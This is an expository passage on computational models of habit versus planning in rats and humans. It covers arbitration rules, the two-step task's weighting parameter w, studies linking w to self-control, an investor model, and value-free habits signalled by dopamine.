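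In the simulations, the planner's estimates were always more certain than the cache's early in training, even though both systems started with equal uncertainty. With more training, the cache's estimates became more certain than the planner's for the lever press, but never for magazine entry, which takes one less step of search to evaluate. When there were two actions for two foods, the agent had less experience of each. This hurt the cache more because it uses experience less efficiently, so the planner kept control of both actions. The model reproduces the shift to habit and both exceptions with a single rule.

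The shift from planning to habit depends on the computational noise. Without it, the planner would have no disadvantage to offset its better use of the data, and there would be no reason for long training to produce habits. Daw and colleagues assumed this noise rather than measuring it, and they did not try to match the rats' response rates. They aimed to explain the direction of each factor's effect, which is somewhat easier to get right when the amount of noise can be adjusted.

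With some kinds of devaluation, a rat changes its behavior only if it has tasted the food again afterward. Psychologists usually assume that the taste lowers the value the planner assigns to the food. Daw and colleagues suggest that this value is already lower, and that the taste makes the planner's estimate more certain and so makes the planner more likely to control behavior. Their theory makes the risky prediction that rats whose habit system no longer works should respond to devaluation without tasting the food again.

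Relying on the controller with the less uncertain estimate is a sensible rule, but it can go wrong. Devaluation happens away from the lever, so it changes neither the model-free controller's cached value for pressing the lever nor the uncertainty of that value. The rat then relies on the controller that should usually be more accurate, in a situation that experimenters have designed to make it less accurate.

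### How long the habit lags behind

A habit corrects itself slowly if the rat keeps earning the food and finding it worthless. Suppose that both actions start with a cached value of 1, the learning rate is 0.1, and the reward is now 0. Each trial reduces the value of entering the magazine by a tenth, so after n trials the value is 0.9ⁿ. It falls below half after 7 trials and below a tenth after 22.

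The cached value of pressing the lever takes longer to fall, because it moves towards the value of entering the magazine, which is still falling. With no discounting, the value of the lever press after n trials is 0.9ⁿ · (1 + n/9).

| Trials with worthless food | Cached value of entering the magazine | Cached value of pressing the lever | Planner's value for both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
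| 7 | 0.48 | 0.85 | 0 |
| 17 | 0.17 | 0.48 | 0 |
| 22 | 0.10 | 0.34 | 0 |
| 38 | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0 |

A longer chain of actions would add more delay. A higher learning rate would shorten the lag, but it would also make the cached values fluctuate more with chance outcomes. At a rate of 0.5 instead of 0.1, the value of entering the magazine falls below a tenth after 4 trials instead of 22. But if a lever gives a reward of 1 half the time and 0 otherwise, its cached value typically differs from the true average by about 0.29 at a rate of 0.5, compared with about 0.11 at a rate of 0.1.

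### Planning takes time

In the 2005 model, both controllers work out their values on every trial and the agent then discards one of the answers, so a habit saves no time. Keramati, Dezfouli and Piray (2011), in *Speed/Accuracy Trade-Off between the Habitual and the Goal-Directed Processes*, object that this does not fit what animals do. Rats learning a maze pause at junctions to look each way, and they do this less as they learn. People respond more slowly while working out a rule than once they have found it. Keramati and colleagues also call the computational noise ad hoc, because it lumps together time, memory and every other limit on planning.

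In their own model, the habit always produces an estimate, and the agent plans only if that is worth the time. Information about an action is useful if it would change the agent's choice, either by showing that the apparent best action is worse than the runner-up or by showing that some other action is better than the apparent best. The agent averages the size of this improvement over all the values that the habit considers possible. The result is the value of perfect information, VPI, and the agent plans when

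VPI > R · τ

where R is the average reward that the agent has been earning per unit of time and τ is how long the planning takes.

Suppose that the habit system values the lever at 0.6 on average, with equal chances that it is really worth 0.3 or 0.9, and that the alternative is worth 0.5. If the lever is really worth 0.9, finding out changes nothing. If it is worth 0.3, the agent switches and gains 0.2. The two cases are equally likely, so the VPI is half of 0.2, or 0.1. If planning takes one second, the agent should plan if it normally earns 0.05 a second, but not if it earns 0.2. If further training narrows the lever's possible values to 0.55 and 0.65, the VPI is zero, because the lever is better than the alternative either way.

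In the simulation, an agent with 40 trials of training was still planning when the food became aversive, and it immediately stopped preferring the lever. An agent with 240 trials had stopped planning after about 100, and it kept pressing. During the test without food, its average reward dropped, so it gave up less reward by taking time to plan, and the values of its two options moved closer together. Eventually it began to plan again and stopped preferring the lever.

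The two models make different predictions about an agent choosing between two familiar options when one is clearly better. Under Keramati and colleagues' rule, the choice should become habitual because more information would not change it. In the 2005 model, the gap between the options is irrelevant and the planner should stay in control. Keramati and colleagues knew of no experiment that had tested this. Their model also has a weakness, because it assumes that planning yields the true values. In a task that is new to both controllers, the agent would take time to plan even though the planner has no useful information.

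Lee, Shimojo and O'Doherty, in *Neural Computations Underlying Arbitration between Model-Based and Model-free Learning* (2014), proposed an arbitration rule that takes very little computation, which matters if the point of a habit is to save effort. Each controller's reliability depends on how wrong it has been lately. The habit's errors are reward prediction errors, and the planner's are state prediction errors, which measure how surprising the latest transition was. If the planner gave a 90% chance to the state that followed, the error is 0.1, and if it gave only a 10% chance, the error is 0.9. The agent blends the two controllers' values, giving more weight to the more reliable one.

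*Task complexity interacts with state-space uncertainty* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2019) tested an extended version of this rule on 24 people. In some blocks of trials, an action led to its usual result 90% of the time, and in others two results were equally likely. A planner with accurate estimates of these odds makes an average state prediction error of 0.18 in the first case and 0.5 in the second. As the rule implies, people relied less on planning when transitions were unpredictable. They planned more when they had more options, unless the transitions were unpredictable as well. Kim and colleagues had expected extra options to overload the planner and push people towards habit. In brain scans, activity in the lower side of the prefrontal cortex tracked the reliability of both controllers, as Lee and colleagues had also reported.

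Under all these rules, learning that a food is now bad changes the planner's value for the lever but does not by itself give the planner control. In Keramati and colleagues' model, the decision to plan depends only on the habit's estimates, and in Lee and colleagues' model it depends on past errors, so the news does not affect that decision until the agent acts on the old values and is surprised by the result.

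### Self-control as a budget

In *Deciding How To Decide* (2015), Boureau, Sokol-Hessner and Daw extend this reasoning from rats and levers to self-control in general. A standard laboratory test measures how long someone can keep a hand in painfully cold water. Pulling it out is the automatic response, and overriding that response takes attention and working memory that the person could use for something else. Boureau and colleagues suggest that people exert control when the likely benefit exceeds the value of those other uses. A person who gives in may therefore have made a reasonable decision about how to use limited attention and working memory.

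Calculating that trade-off exactly would take more thought than it saved, so they propose a rough guide:

Net benefit of control ≈ controllability − average reward

Controllability is how much the agent's choices matter, for example the gap between the best action and a random one. Average reward represents what the agent could earn by spending its time elsewhere. Suppose a habitual choice takes 1 second and earns a reward of 1, and a planned choice takes 3 seconds and earns 1.5. Planning earns an extra 0.5 for an extra 2 seconds, so it is worthwhile only if the agent could earn less than 0.25 per second elsewhere.

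This resembles Fudenberg and Levine's model, where the diner also compares the benefit of self-control with its cost. But their cost comes from the pleasure the short-run self gives up, so it rises when the cake is tastier. Boureau and colleagues' account doesn't require a separate self that wants the cake. The cost is the lost opportunity to use one's attention for something else, so it rises when there is something better to do, even if the cake is the same.

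The evidence for this broader theory is weaker than for the rat models. Boureau and colleagues acknowledge that most experiments on human effort don't objectively measure what people lose and gain by making an effort, and they have no settled explanation for why self-control seems to get harder during an experiment. They also point out that resisting unhealthy food mostly means suppressing a Pavlovian response, an innate tendency such as approaching visible food. Such a response is automatic, like a habit, but it evolved rather than being learned from its results. The typical temptation may therefore not come from cached values.

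### Cached values already include the future

Daw and colleagues contrast their theory with the idea from economics that an impulsive, emotional system interferes with a rational one. In their model, "both controllers are pursuing identical rational ends." This is an assumption of the model, not a finding about rats. But the model shows that an agent can keep doing what it no longer has reason to do even if no part of it is short-sighted.

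The reason is in the update rule. A cached value stops changing, on average, when the prediction error averages zero, which happens when

Q(s, a) = r + γ · max Q(s′, a′)

with r and the next state averaged over chance. The value on the right has settled in the same way, so it equals the next reward plus γ times the value after that. Continuing down the chain gives r + γr′ + γ²r″ and so on, which is exactly the sum that a planner computes by looking ahead. Keramati and colleagues make the same point: in a stable world, cached values converge on the discounted total of all future reward.

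In Fudenberg and Levine's diner example, cake gives 5 now and takes away 6 later, and fruit gives 2. A habit with the same reward and discounting as the long-run self would eventually assign cake a value of 5 − 6 = −1 and fruit a value of 2, so it would favor the fruit. The short-run self would still assign cake 5 and fruit 2, however many times the diner had made the choice.

By the full-information test, the controllers in the 2005 model differ only in their estimates, unlike the dual selves. This affects who gains or loses when an option disappears. The short-run self loses when the cake is taken away, but taking the lever away from a rat that no longer wants its pellets deprives no part of the rat of anything it would still value after enough experience.

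But "enough experience" can be a lot, and a habit with less can look very short-sighted. Suppose the diner's habit starts with values of 0 and a learning rate of 0.1, and the harm from the cake, which counts for 6, comes the next morning. The pleasure raises the cached value of cake at the first dinner, but the harm has to lower the value of the morning after before it can start to lower the value of the cake.

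| Times the diner has tried each dessert | Cached value of cake | Cached value of fruit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| 5 | 1.56 | 0.82 |
| 12 | 1.54 | 1.44 |
| 13 | 1.46 | 1.49 |
| 50 | −0.82 | 1.99 |

For the first 12 tastings of each dessert, the habit ranks cake above fruit, just as the short-run self does. An observer who stopped there would conclude that the diner had a short-sighted self. This case is favorable for learning because the harm always arrives the next day, in a situation that the habit distinguishes from other mornings. If the harm were heart disease at sixty, the diner would not get fifty chances to learn from it, and the habit might favor cake for life. Cached values are not myopic once they converge, but a human lifetime may be too short for some of them to do so.

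A changing world raises a different problem, because the two controllers may never stop disagreeing. Suppose that one option alternates between paying 1 for ten trials and 0 for ten trials, while another always pays 0.5. The planner learns of each change at once. The habit updates its cached value for the first option on every trial, whether or not the agent takes that option, with a learning rate of 0.1. This value keeps swinging between about 0.26 and 0.74. After each change, the habit favors the wrong option for four trials, so the two controllers disagree on 40% of trials.

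The model-based and model-free systems have the same aim throughout, so lasting disagreement does not prove a difference of aim. The relevant difference is that a habit would come to agree with the model-based system if the environment stayed the same for long enough, whereas a short-run self would still disagree with a long-run self.

The planner should sometimes keep the option even when the disagreement lasts. If habit made every choice in this example, the agent would earn an average of 0.55 per trial, compared with 0.5 without the changing option, so keeping the option is better despite habit's lag. If the changes came every five trials instead of every ten, habit would choose wrongly three times out of five and earn only 0.45, so removing the option would be better.

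The planner in the 2005 model would not make that calculation. It values each action by assuming that the agent "chooses optimally thereafter", so it ignores the possibility that a habit will take over later. Suppose that the food is now worth −1, as in Keramati and colleagues' simulation, that doing nothing is worth 0, and that the overtrained agent will press the lever with a probability of 98%. The planner assumes that the agent will leave the lever alone, so it values the situation at 0 with or without the lever and would give up nothing to have it removed. A planner that took the habit into account would value the situation with the lever at −0.98, and would give up anything less than 0.98 to remove it.

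The model's agent therefore fails the commitment test, even though it could benefit from commitment. The driver who would pay to close the old road passed only because that driver's planner could predict how often inattention would leave the turn to habit. It is unknown whether a rat's planner can predict anything similar, because none of these experiments gave the rats a way to get rid of the lever.

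## The two-step task: how people mix planning with cached values

Devaluing a food shows only briefly which controller is guiding a rat, because a rat that keeps earning the food soon learns that it is no good. In *Model-based influences on humans' choices and striatal prediction errors* (2011), Daw, Gershman and colleagues devised a game for people, known as the two-step task, in which the value of each outcome keeps changing, so the test repeats over hundreds of trials. Each player also gets a number, w, for how much they plan, and some researchers have hoped that w would explain who keeps to a diet and who doesn't.

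### Winning after a rare transition

On each trial, the player first chooses between two symbols, A and B. A usually leads to a pink screen and B to a blue one, but 30% of the time each leads to the other screen. Each screen offers a choice between two more symbols, and each of these four symbols has its own chance of paying out money. These chances drift slowly between 25% and 75%, so the player has to keep learning.

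Suppose the player chooses A, lands on the blue screen by a rare transition, and wins. A model-free controller is now more likely to choose A again, because A was followed by a win. A model-based controller is more likely to switch to B, because the win raises its estimate of the blue screen's value and B usually leads there. If the player doesn't win, the model-free controller becomes less likely to choose A and the model-based controller more likely. After a common transition, the two controllers agree.

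If all values start at 0.5 and the learning rate is 0.4, the win raises the value of the winning blue symbol from 0.5 to 0.7. The planner calculates the value of each first choice from the best symbol on each screen, so A is worth 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.56 and B is worth 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.64. The model-free controller credits the win to A, raising its cached value to 0.7, and leaves B at 0.5.

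Daw and colleagues assumed that the player chooses by a weighted average of the two estimates:

Q_net(a) = w · Q_MB(a) + (1 − w) · Q_MF(a)

Q_MB is the model-based value and Q_MF is the cached value. A player with w = 1 only plans, and one with w = 0 relies entirely on cached values. As in the 2005 model of rats, the player chooses randomly, with a higher probability for the symbol with the higher value. In that model, the more certain controller determined the choice alone, whereas here both contribute to every first choice.

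| After a rare transition and a win | Value of A | Value of B |
|---|---|---|
| Model-based | 0.56 | 0.64 |
| Cached | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| Weighted average, w = 0.39 | 0.65 | 0.55 |
| Weighted average, w = 0.8 | 0.59 | 0.61 |

In the simplified example, the driver's cached value for the first turn changed only on a later trip, after the value of the street had changed. In Daw and colleagues' model, the final reward also adjusts the value of the first choice immediately, to a degree λ between 0 and 1. The example uses λ = 1, while the median player in their experiment had a λ of 0.57.

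### Seventeen people in a scanner

Seventeen adults each played 201 trials while a scanner recorded their brain activity. They had practiced for 50 trials, and they knew that each first symbol led mainly to one screen, but they didn't know which one.

Their choices showed both patterns. Winning made them more likely to repeat the first choice, as expected from cached values, and this effect depended on whether the transition had been common or rare, as expected from planning. Of the 17 participants, 14 clearly showed the first pattern, 10 the second, and 7 both. The median w was 0.39, and the middle half of the group fell between 0.29 and 0.59.

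Activity in the ventral striatum, a region deep in the brain, rises and falls with reward prediction errors, which most researchers had assumed were model-free. To the experimenters' surprise, a mixture of model-free and model-based predictions fitted the activity in this experiment better than model-free predictions alone did, and the model-based share was larger in people with a higher w. Daw and colleagues concluded that the brain may not contain a separate model-free learner. They also warned that this sort of scan blends signals from several sources, so two separate learners might still be affecting activity in the region.

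One possibility they suggest is that planning helps train the habit. If the planner's predictions supplied some of the prediction errors, the habit would gradually store the planner's recommendations and could later carry them out without planning. Fudenberg and Levine's conjecture that a long-run self might train a short-run self has the same structure. A planner that could do this could retrain a bad habit instead of removing its options.

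### Do people plan more when planning pays?

The original game gives players little reason to plan. Kool, Cushman and Gershman (2016), in *When Does Model-Based Control Pay Off?*, simulated players with different values of w and found that the planners earned no more than the others. Among 197 real players, the correlation between w and earnings was only 0.10. One reason is that the first choice has little effect on earnings. If the best blue symbol pays 60% of the time and the best pink symbol 50%, choosing B rather than A gains only four extra wins in a hundred trials. A single win or loss is also weak evidence of a symbol's true chance of paying.

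They therefore built a version in which planning earns more points. Each trial begins at one of two starting screens. Both offer a choice between the same two destinations, and the player always reaches the one chosen. The number of points each destination gives drifts over time. A player who finds a high-scoring destination from one starting screen can use that discovery at the other only by planning, because the cached values for the two screens are separate. In this version, the correlation between w and earnings was 0.55 among 184 people, and players planned more than in the original game.

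That increase might have been automatic. For instance, the new version included negative rewards, and the threat of a loss might make people think harder whether or not thinking helps. Kool, Gershman and Cushman (2017), in *Cost-Benefit Arbitration Between Multiple Reinforcement-Learning Systems*, tested this by raising the stakes on randomly chosen trials, when a cue told players that rewards would be five times as large. About 100 people played the new version and about 100 played the original.

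In the new version, the median w was 0.65 on low-stakes trials and 0.87 on high-stakes trials. In the original, it was 0.17 and 0.31, a difference that was not statistically significant. These figures come from an analysis in the supplement to Kool's paper that lets every parameter vary with the stakes. Since the median rose in both versions, the better evidence that they differ is a direct comparison, which found a significant difference in the effect of stakes (p = 0.014). Players of the original game did respond to the cue, choosing higher-valued options more consistently when the stakes were high.

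In a later review, *Competition and Cooperation Between Multiple Reinforcement Learning Systems*, Kool, Cushman and Gershman propose that people store a value for each controller, equal to the average reward it has earned in the current task, minus a penalty if it is the planner. People can look up this value quickly, so they don't have to plan in order to decide whether to plan. In *When models matter*, Held, Lesage and colleagues (2025) add that people plan more after spending time in an environment that rewards planning, which fits the idea that they learn the value of planning.

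Kool and colleagues argue that the effect of stakes counts against rules based on uncertainty, because a larger prize doesn't make either controller more accurate. This objection is fair to the 2005 model but seems less fair to the model of Keramati and colleagues, in which the agent plans when the value of perfect information exceeds the average reward it would forgo. If the agent multiplies all its estimates for a trial by five, the value of information rises fivefold, while the average reward barely changes. Their rule would then predict more planning at high stakes, as Kool and colleagues found.

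The cost of planning in these experiments differs from Fudenberg and Levine's self-control cost in how it affects choices when the stakes rise. With k = 0.5, the diner values fruit at 0.5 and cake at −1 after self-control costs. Multiplying every utility by five changes these values to 2.5 and −5, so the diner still chooses fruit. With the convex cost, the diner switches to cake, because choosing fruit now means forgoing 15 units of immediate pleasure instead of 3. The fruit is worth 10 − 15²/4 = −46.25, against −5 for the cake. If planning has a fixed cost, higher stakes encourage it, because a larger prize is more likely to justify the cost. Nothing in the two-step task tempted players, and they responded to higher stakes as if they faced a cost of thinking.

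### Planning with the wrong model

All of this assumes that a player who repeats A after a rare win is using a cached value. *Humans primarily use model-based inference in the two-stage task* (Feher da Silva and Hare, 2020) argues that many such players are planning with a mistaken idea of how the game works.

Suppose a player believes that A now leads to the blue screen 60% of the time and B 40%. After the rare win, this player values A at 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.62 and B at 0.58, and so repeats A. The player has looked ahead at every step, but the choice would count as model-free under the formula with w.

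Feher da Silva and Hare (2018) came to this idea by accident. In their conference poster, *Model-free or muddled models in the two-stage task?*, they report that they had designed a two-stage task to study habits and found that rewards affected choices in ways that neither controller could explain. They concluded that their players had misunderstood the task, so they replaced abstract symbols and probabilities with stories about physical causes. One story was about magic carpets and the other about spaceships, and each gave a reason for the rare transitions. A total of 45 people played the two versions.

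With these instructions, the players behaved almost like pure planners. Feher da Silva and Hare simulated planners with mistaken models and showed that the standard analysis can misclassify them as mixing planning with cached values. They also reanalyzed published data and found signs that many participants had misunderstood the game.

Other work partly supports this. Castro Rodrigues (2022) interprets the evidence as showing that fuller, clearer instructions increase the influence of planning. His team had 200 people play a similar game without telling them how it worked, and according to Neuroscience News' *How Good Are We at Finding Optimal Solutions to Complex Problems?*, only a small minority became planners through experience alone. The others may have relied on cached values or a wrong model. Good instructions seem to reduce model-free influence, but how much is less settled.

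Ding and Cockburn, in *Model-based and model-free valuation signals in the human brain vary markedly*, report a large brain-imaging study in which model-based signals in the prefrontal cortex were strong in people who planned and weak in those who didn't, while model-free signals appeared in everyone. In a doctoral thesis, Ding presents these results as an answer to doubts about whether the model-free system exists in this task. The results suggest that the brain computes cached values, but they can't show that those values drive anyone's choices, because the model-free signals were equally present in people whose choices didn't reflect them.

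Kool and colleagues' review describes an experiment by Otto and colleagues in which players had to hold two numbers in memory during some trials. Planning almost disappeared on those trials. A fixed misunderstanding of the rules wouldn't make the same person plan on one trial and not on another. Distracted players might still fall back on a simpler model, though, so the experiment doesn't entirely rule out Feher da Silva and Hare's explanation.

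A low w is therefore good evidence that someone is not planning with the correct model of the game, but weaker evidence that a habit is in control. This limits what we could learn from w about a struggle between two selves.

### Does w measure self-control?

The weight w could be read as a measure of willpower. Daw and colleagues end their 2011 paper by suggesting that habitual control may lie behind overeating and undersaving, and Kool and colleagues cite Fudenberg and Levine's dual-self model alongside theories of habit and planning, as if they all described the same two systems. If they did, people with a high w should give in to temptation less often.

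Dück, Overmeyer and colleagues (2026), in *Dissecting the interplay of model-based control, impulsivity and compulsivity on self-control*, tested this on 236 people aged 18 to 45 from the general population. Each played 500 trials of the two-step task while electrodes on the scalp recorded brain activity. For a week, they also carried a study smartphone that prompted them eight times a day to report whether they had felt a desire in the past hour. If they had, they reported how strong it was, whether and how strongly it conflicted with another goal, whether they had tried to resist it, and whether they had acted on it.

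People reported a desire at about 72% of the prompts they answered. About 40% of the desires conflicted with a goal, and people acted on 56% of these. They were more likely to act on stronger desires and less likely to act on those that conflicted more with their goals.

Planning made no detectable difference. The analysis covered 13,190 prompts, and w did not predict whether people acted on their desires, either by itself or in combination with their scores for impulsivity or compulsivity. (Impulsivity here means rash action without regard to consequences, and compulsivity means repeating an action despite bad consequences. Questionnaires measured both.)

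Dück and colleagues also looked for signs of planning in two brain responses. The feedback-related negativity appears over the front and middle of the scalp about a quarter of a second after the player sees the outcome, and the P3 appears slightly later and further back. The researchers measured how much each response to a prediction error depended on whether the transition had been common or rare, since only someone using a model of the game should treat common and rare transitions differently. Both responses showed this dependence across the group, but its strength in a given person did not predict whether that person gave in to desires.

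The brain measures were related to acting on desires only in combination with personality. A stronger planning signal in the feedback-related negativity went with acting on fewer desires in people with low compulsivity and in highly impulsive people, but with acting on more in people with high compulsivity and low impulsivity. Dück and colleagues suggest that planning makes compulsive people more aware of their desires and conflicts without helping them to act on that awareness.

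There are several reasons to doubt this result. Only two of the six interactions between brain measures and personality were significant, with p values of 0.033 and 0.037. The corresponding interactions for the P3 were nearly as large but in the opposite direction, which is hard to explain if both responses measure planning. When Dück and colleagues split people by high, average and low scores on the two traits, the effect of the planning signal was less than two standard errors from zero in all nine groups. Adding the interactions made the statistical model slightly worse by a standard measure that penalizes complexity. When they looked only at desires that conflicted with a goal, where self-control should matter most, neither the brain measures nor the personality scores added anything.

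The null result for w has limits too. Prompts at which people felt no desire counted as cases of not giving in, with every rating set to zero, so the main analysis partly measures how often people feel desires. The count of 13,190 prompts is also puzzling, because people answered an average of 48.63 of their 56 prompts, which makes about 11,500 answers for 236 people. The count is close to the total number of prompts sent, so it may include some that people missed.

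Noise in the estimates of w would make a real link harder to find. Shahar, Hauser and colleagues (2019), in *Improving the reliability of model-based decision-making estimates*, tried to make estimates from the task steadier by using reaction times as well as choices. Still, if w simply measured willpower, the relationship would be strong, and 236 people and a week of prompts should have been enough to detect it.

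*Goal-directed behavior and hippocampal activity predict real-life impact of drinking intentions* studied people with alcohol use disorder and found that w was no lower in severe cases than in mild ones, but that goal-directed behavior did predict how much people's intentions about drinking affected what they did in daily life. Planning may help people carry out an intention without making them more likely to have a good one.

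### Planning and patience

Researchers can also connect w with the dual-self model by testing whether people who plan more are more patient. If cached values belonged to a short-run self like Fudenberg and Levine's, people who rely more on them should prefer smaller rewards that come sooner.

*Does temporal discounting explain unhealthy behavior?* (Story, Vlaev and colleagues, 2014) reviewed 112 studies of impatience and health. People who discount future money steeply are more likely to smoke, with a moderate difference between smokers and non-smokers. But a person's impatience about money is a poor predictor of their impatience about health, and some people prefer an illness to come sooner to get it over with. These findings are hard to reconcile with a single short-sighted self that applies one discount rate to everything.

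Story and colleagues also argue that steep discounting can't explain why people so often act against their intentions in response to a cue, such as the sight of a cigarette, or a change in their state, such as hunger. They propose that discounting and habit matter at different stages. Someone may start smoking because they give little weight to distant harm to their health, and repetition then makes smoking habitual. If that person later cares more about their health, the planner assigns smoking a lower value, but the cue still sets off the habit.

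On this account, a person could rely heavily on habit without being impatient. A person can also look impatient because a habit is still being learned. After five tastings of each dessert, the diner's habit values were 1.56 for cake and 0.82 for fruit, while the planner's values were −1 and 2. With w = 0.1, the weighted averages are 1.30 for cake and 0.94 for fruit, so the diner favors cake. With w = 0.39, they are 0.56 and 1.28, so the diner favors fruit. The second diner appears more patient, although both controllers in both diners use the same discount factor. After 50 tastings, a diner favors fruit whatever the value of w.

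A correlation between w and patience would therefore not show that the habit discounts more steeply. Asking people whether they want $10 today or $15 in a month would not help much either. Nobody has learned the value of that offer by trial and error, so cached values contribute little to the answer. If planners did give more patient answers, a shared ability could explain both. Kool and colleagues' review links planning in the two-step task to working memory and general intelligence, and either might also help someone think about next month.

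### An investor with two ways of learning

Economists have begun to use the weighted mix without adding a self-control cost. *Model-free and Model-based Learning as Joint Drivers of Investor Behavior* (Barberis and Jin, 2026) considers an investor who divides their wealth between the stock market and a safe asset. The investor's single objective is to maximize the expected logarithm of their wealth at the uncertain date when they will need the money. Both systems estimate how well each possible allocation serves this objective, and the investor acts on a weighted average of the two estimates.

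The model-based system learns what returns to expect by watching the market, while the model-free system learns only by trying an allocation and seeing how the whole portfolio does. Suppose the investor starts with 20% in stocks, both systems begin with no experience, and stocks then rise by 30%. The portfolio gains 6%, a log return of 0.058. With a learning rate of 0.5, the model-free value of holding 20% rises from 0 to 0.029, while the value of holding 80% stays at 0 because the investor has never tried it. The model-free system therefore favors staying at 20%. The model-based system now expects high returns, at which holding 80% would earn a log return of 0.215, so it favors buying more stocks.

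Barberis and Jin use this conflict to explain a gap between what investors believe and what they do. In surveys, investors' predictions of future returns closely follow recent returns. Their holdings respond less to recent returns and more to returns from years ago. In the model, only the model-based system forms beliefs, so it alone shapes the survey answers, while both systems shape the holdings. The model-free system has a long memory because it mostly updates the values of the allocation the investor has just tried and others close to it, so its other values still reflect old experience.

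This investor, who calls stocks attractive and then fails to buy any, faces no temptation and loses no utility by resisting the model-free system. The only loss comes from holding the wrong portfolio, so an economist who suspected a lack of willpower would be mistaken. Barberis and Jin show that, under a wide range of settings, the model reproduces several known facts about investors, including their tendency to leave a portfolio alone for years. This makes their explanation plausible, but it doesn't establish that cached values keep real investors from buying.

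Neither the two-step player nor the investor passes the full-information test. Both controllers are directed at the same reward, and in the player's case they also use the same values for the symbols on the second screen. If the chances of winning stopped drifting, the controllers would normally converge.

In one exception, the two controllers would keep disagreeing however long the player continued, although they have the same reward and the same discounting. Suppose the two pink symbols pay 60% and 25% of the time, both blue symbols pay 58%, and the player sometimes picks the worse symbol by chance, about as often as the median player in the 2011 experiment would. The planner favors A because its model assumes the player will always take the 60% symbol. The cached values favor B because they come from the player's results on the pink screen, which pays about 52% of the time on average.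 The disagreement would end if the planner's model included the player's mistakes, so it is still a difference of estimate, and the cached values are more accurate here.

The two controllers partly pass the control test. With w = 0.39, the player leans towards the planner's option only if the planned values favor it more than 1.56 times as strongly as the cached values favor the other, so either controller can determine which option the player leans towards. However, neither overrules the other in the way that a long-run self overrules a short-run self, because the player uses a weighted sum of both sets of values. If Feher da Silva and Hare are right about most players, those players have only one controller, which uses a faulty model, so there is no second controller to test.

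None of these experiments tests for commitment by letting players pay to remove a symbol. In the models, they have no reason to, because the player and the investor, like the planner in the 2005 model, both plan as if their later choices will be the best ones. Both could gain from removing options if cached values often led them to choose badly, but the investor's planner would be a poor judge of which to remove. In Barberis and Jin's market, past returns carry no information about future ones, so the best share of stocks never changes, yet the model-based system gives extra weight to recent returns. After a good year, the planner might pay to rule out every cautious portfolio, just when the habit of holding one was limiting the effect of this error.

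## Habits that store no values, and whether a controller is a self

A habit with cached values keeps a record of how much reward each action has brought, so we can ask whether it pursues the same reward as the planner. Many psychologists think habits keep no such record. Zhang, van Wissen and colleagues (2021), in *Theory-based Habit Modeling for Enhancing Behavior Prediction*, trace the disagreement to the psychologist Edward Thorndike, who distinguished a law of effect, by which reward strengthens an action, from a law of exercise, by which repetition alone strengthens it.

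### Habits that grow with use

*Habits without Values* (Miller, Shenhav and Ludvig, 2019) presents a model based on the law of exercise. In this model, a habit is a link between a situation and an action, and it gets stronger whenever the agent takes that action in that situation, regardless of reward. *Hierarchical Action Control* (Balleine and Dezfouli, 2019) describes the model as grouping cached values with planning on the goal-directed side. An arbitrator divides control between the goal-directed side and habit, depending on how strongly actions affect outcomes.

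Greenstreet, Martinez Vergara and colleagues (2025), in *Dopaminergic action prediction errors serve as a value-free teaching signal*, write a rule of this kind as

δ = a − A(s)

A(s) ← A(s) + ε · δ

A(s) contains a strength between 0 and 1 for each action in situation s. The term a is 1 for the action just taken and 0 for all others, and ε is the learning rate. The difference δ is the action prediction error, which is large when the action was unexpected in that situation and close to zero once it is routine. The rule has no reward term.

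Suppose that a rat presses a lever 20 times for food it wants, then 10 times for food it no longer wants, and then does something else on the next 10 occasions. The table compares the strength of a value-free habit with a cached value that learns from a reward of 1 or 0. Both have a learning rate of 0.1. (Greenstreet and colleagues ignore negative errors in their simulations, but this example includes them, so an unused habit fades.)

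| Occasions so far | What the rat has just been doing | Habit strength of pressing | Cached value of pressing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | nothing yet | 0 | 0 |
| 20 | pressing for wanted food | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| 30 | pressing for unwanted food | 0.96 | 0.31 |
| 40 | something else | 0.33 | 0.31 |

For the first 20 presses the two numbers are identical, so an experiment with a steady reward cannot distinguish the two kinds of habit. The numbers diverge once the food is worthless, because each press then lowers the cached value but strengthens the value-free habit. After the rat stops pressing, the cached value stays the same, while the value-free habit fades.

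The same difference would matter to the driver who has moved house. If the old road is closed, a mistaken cached value persists, but a value-free habit weakens with each trip along the new road. If the old road stays open, each trip along it helps correct the cached value but strengthens the value-free habit. A bad outcome can weaken a value-free habit only indirectly, by leading another part of the agent to choose differently next time.

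A value-free habit explains why overtrained rats keep pressing for food they no longer want, since the habit never stored the food's value. Greenstreet and colleagues say such models also explain why habits are slow to adapt when an action stops producing its reward. *Understanding dual process cognition via the minimum description length principle* mentions that these models can also explain why people in experiments tend to repeat their earlier choices.

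Cached values also predict that a rat will keep pressing after devaluation, so that finding doesn't distinguish the two theories. Mistakes provide a better test. Because a wrong answer earns nothing, someone who relies on cached values should become less likely to repeat it, whereas a value-free habit makes repeating it more likely. Collins (2025), in *A habit and working memory model as an alternative account*, analyzed a task in which people learned by trial and error which of three responses was correct for each picture. When they had only two or three pictures to learn, they avoided their earlier mistakes, presumably because they remembered them. With six pictures, this tendency disappeared in four of the five datasets that included that many. In two datasets, the mistakes people made late in learning were mostly ones they had made before.

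Across seven datasets totaling 594 people, the best model combined a fast, forgetful working memory with a slow habit that treated "incorrect" exactly like "correct". Such a habit performs at chance by itself. But if working memory leads a person to choose the better option, the habit comes to repeat those choices, and the resulting behavior looks much like learning from reward. Collins suggests that researchers have often mistaken this combination for learning from reward.

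Value-free habits can't fully explain the two-step task, because players were more likely to repeat a first choice after a win than after a loss, and a value-free habit doesn't distinguish between the two. *A computational model of reward learning and habits on social media* (Turner, Gunschera and colleagues, 2026) modeled how long 2,696 Twitter users waited between posts. The models that fitted best combined learning from Likes with a habit unaffected by them. People probably have both kinds of learning, in proportions that depend on the task.

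### A dopamine signal for actions

If the brain learns habits from action prediction errors, some part of it should signal those errors. Greenstreet and colleagues looked for this signal in thirsty mice. A mouse started each trial by poking its nose into a central port, where it heard a burst of mostly high or mostly low tones. The tones indicated whether the left or the right port would give it a drop of water.

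The researchers measured dopamine, a chemical messenger, in two parts of the striatum. In the ventral striatum, it followed reward prediction errors. In the tail, at the back of the striatum, it rose when the mouse moved towards the side opposite the recording site. This response shrank as the mice learned the task, and it was smaller if the mouse had responded to the same sound in the same way the last time. It grew again when white noise replaced a familiar sound. An unexpectedly large drop of water, or none at all, did not significantly change it.

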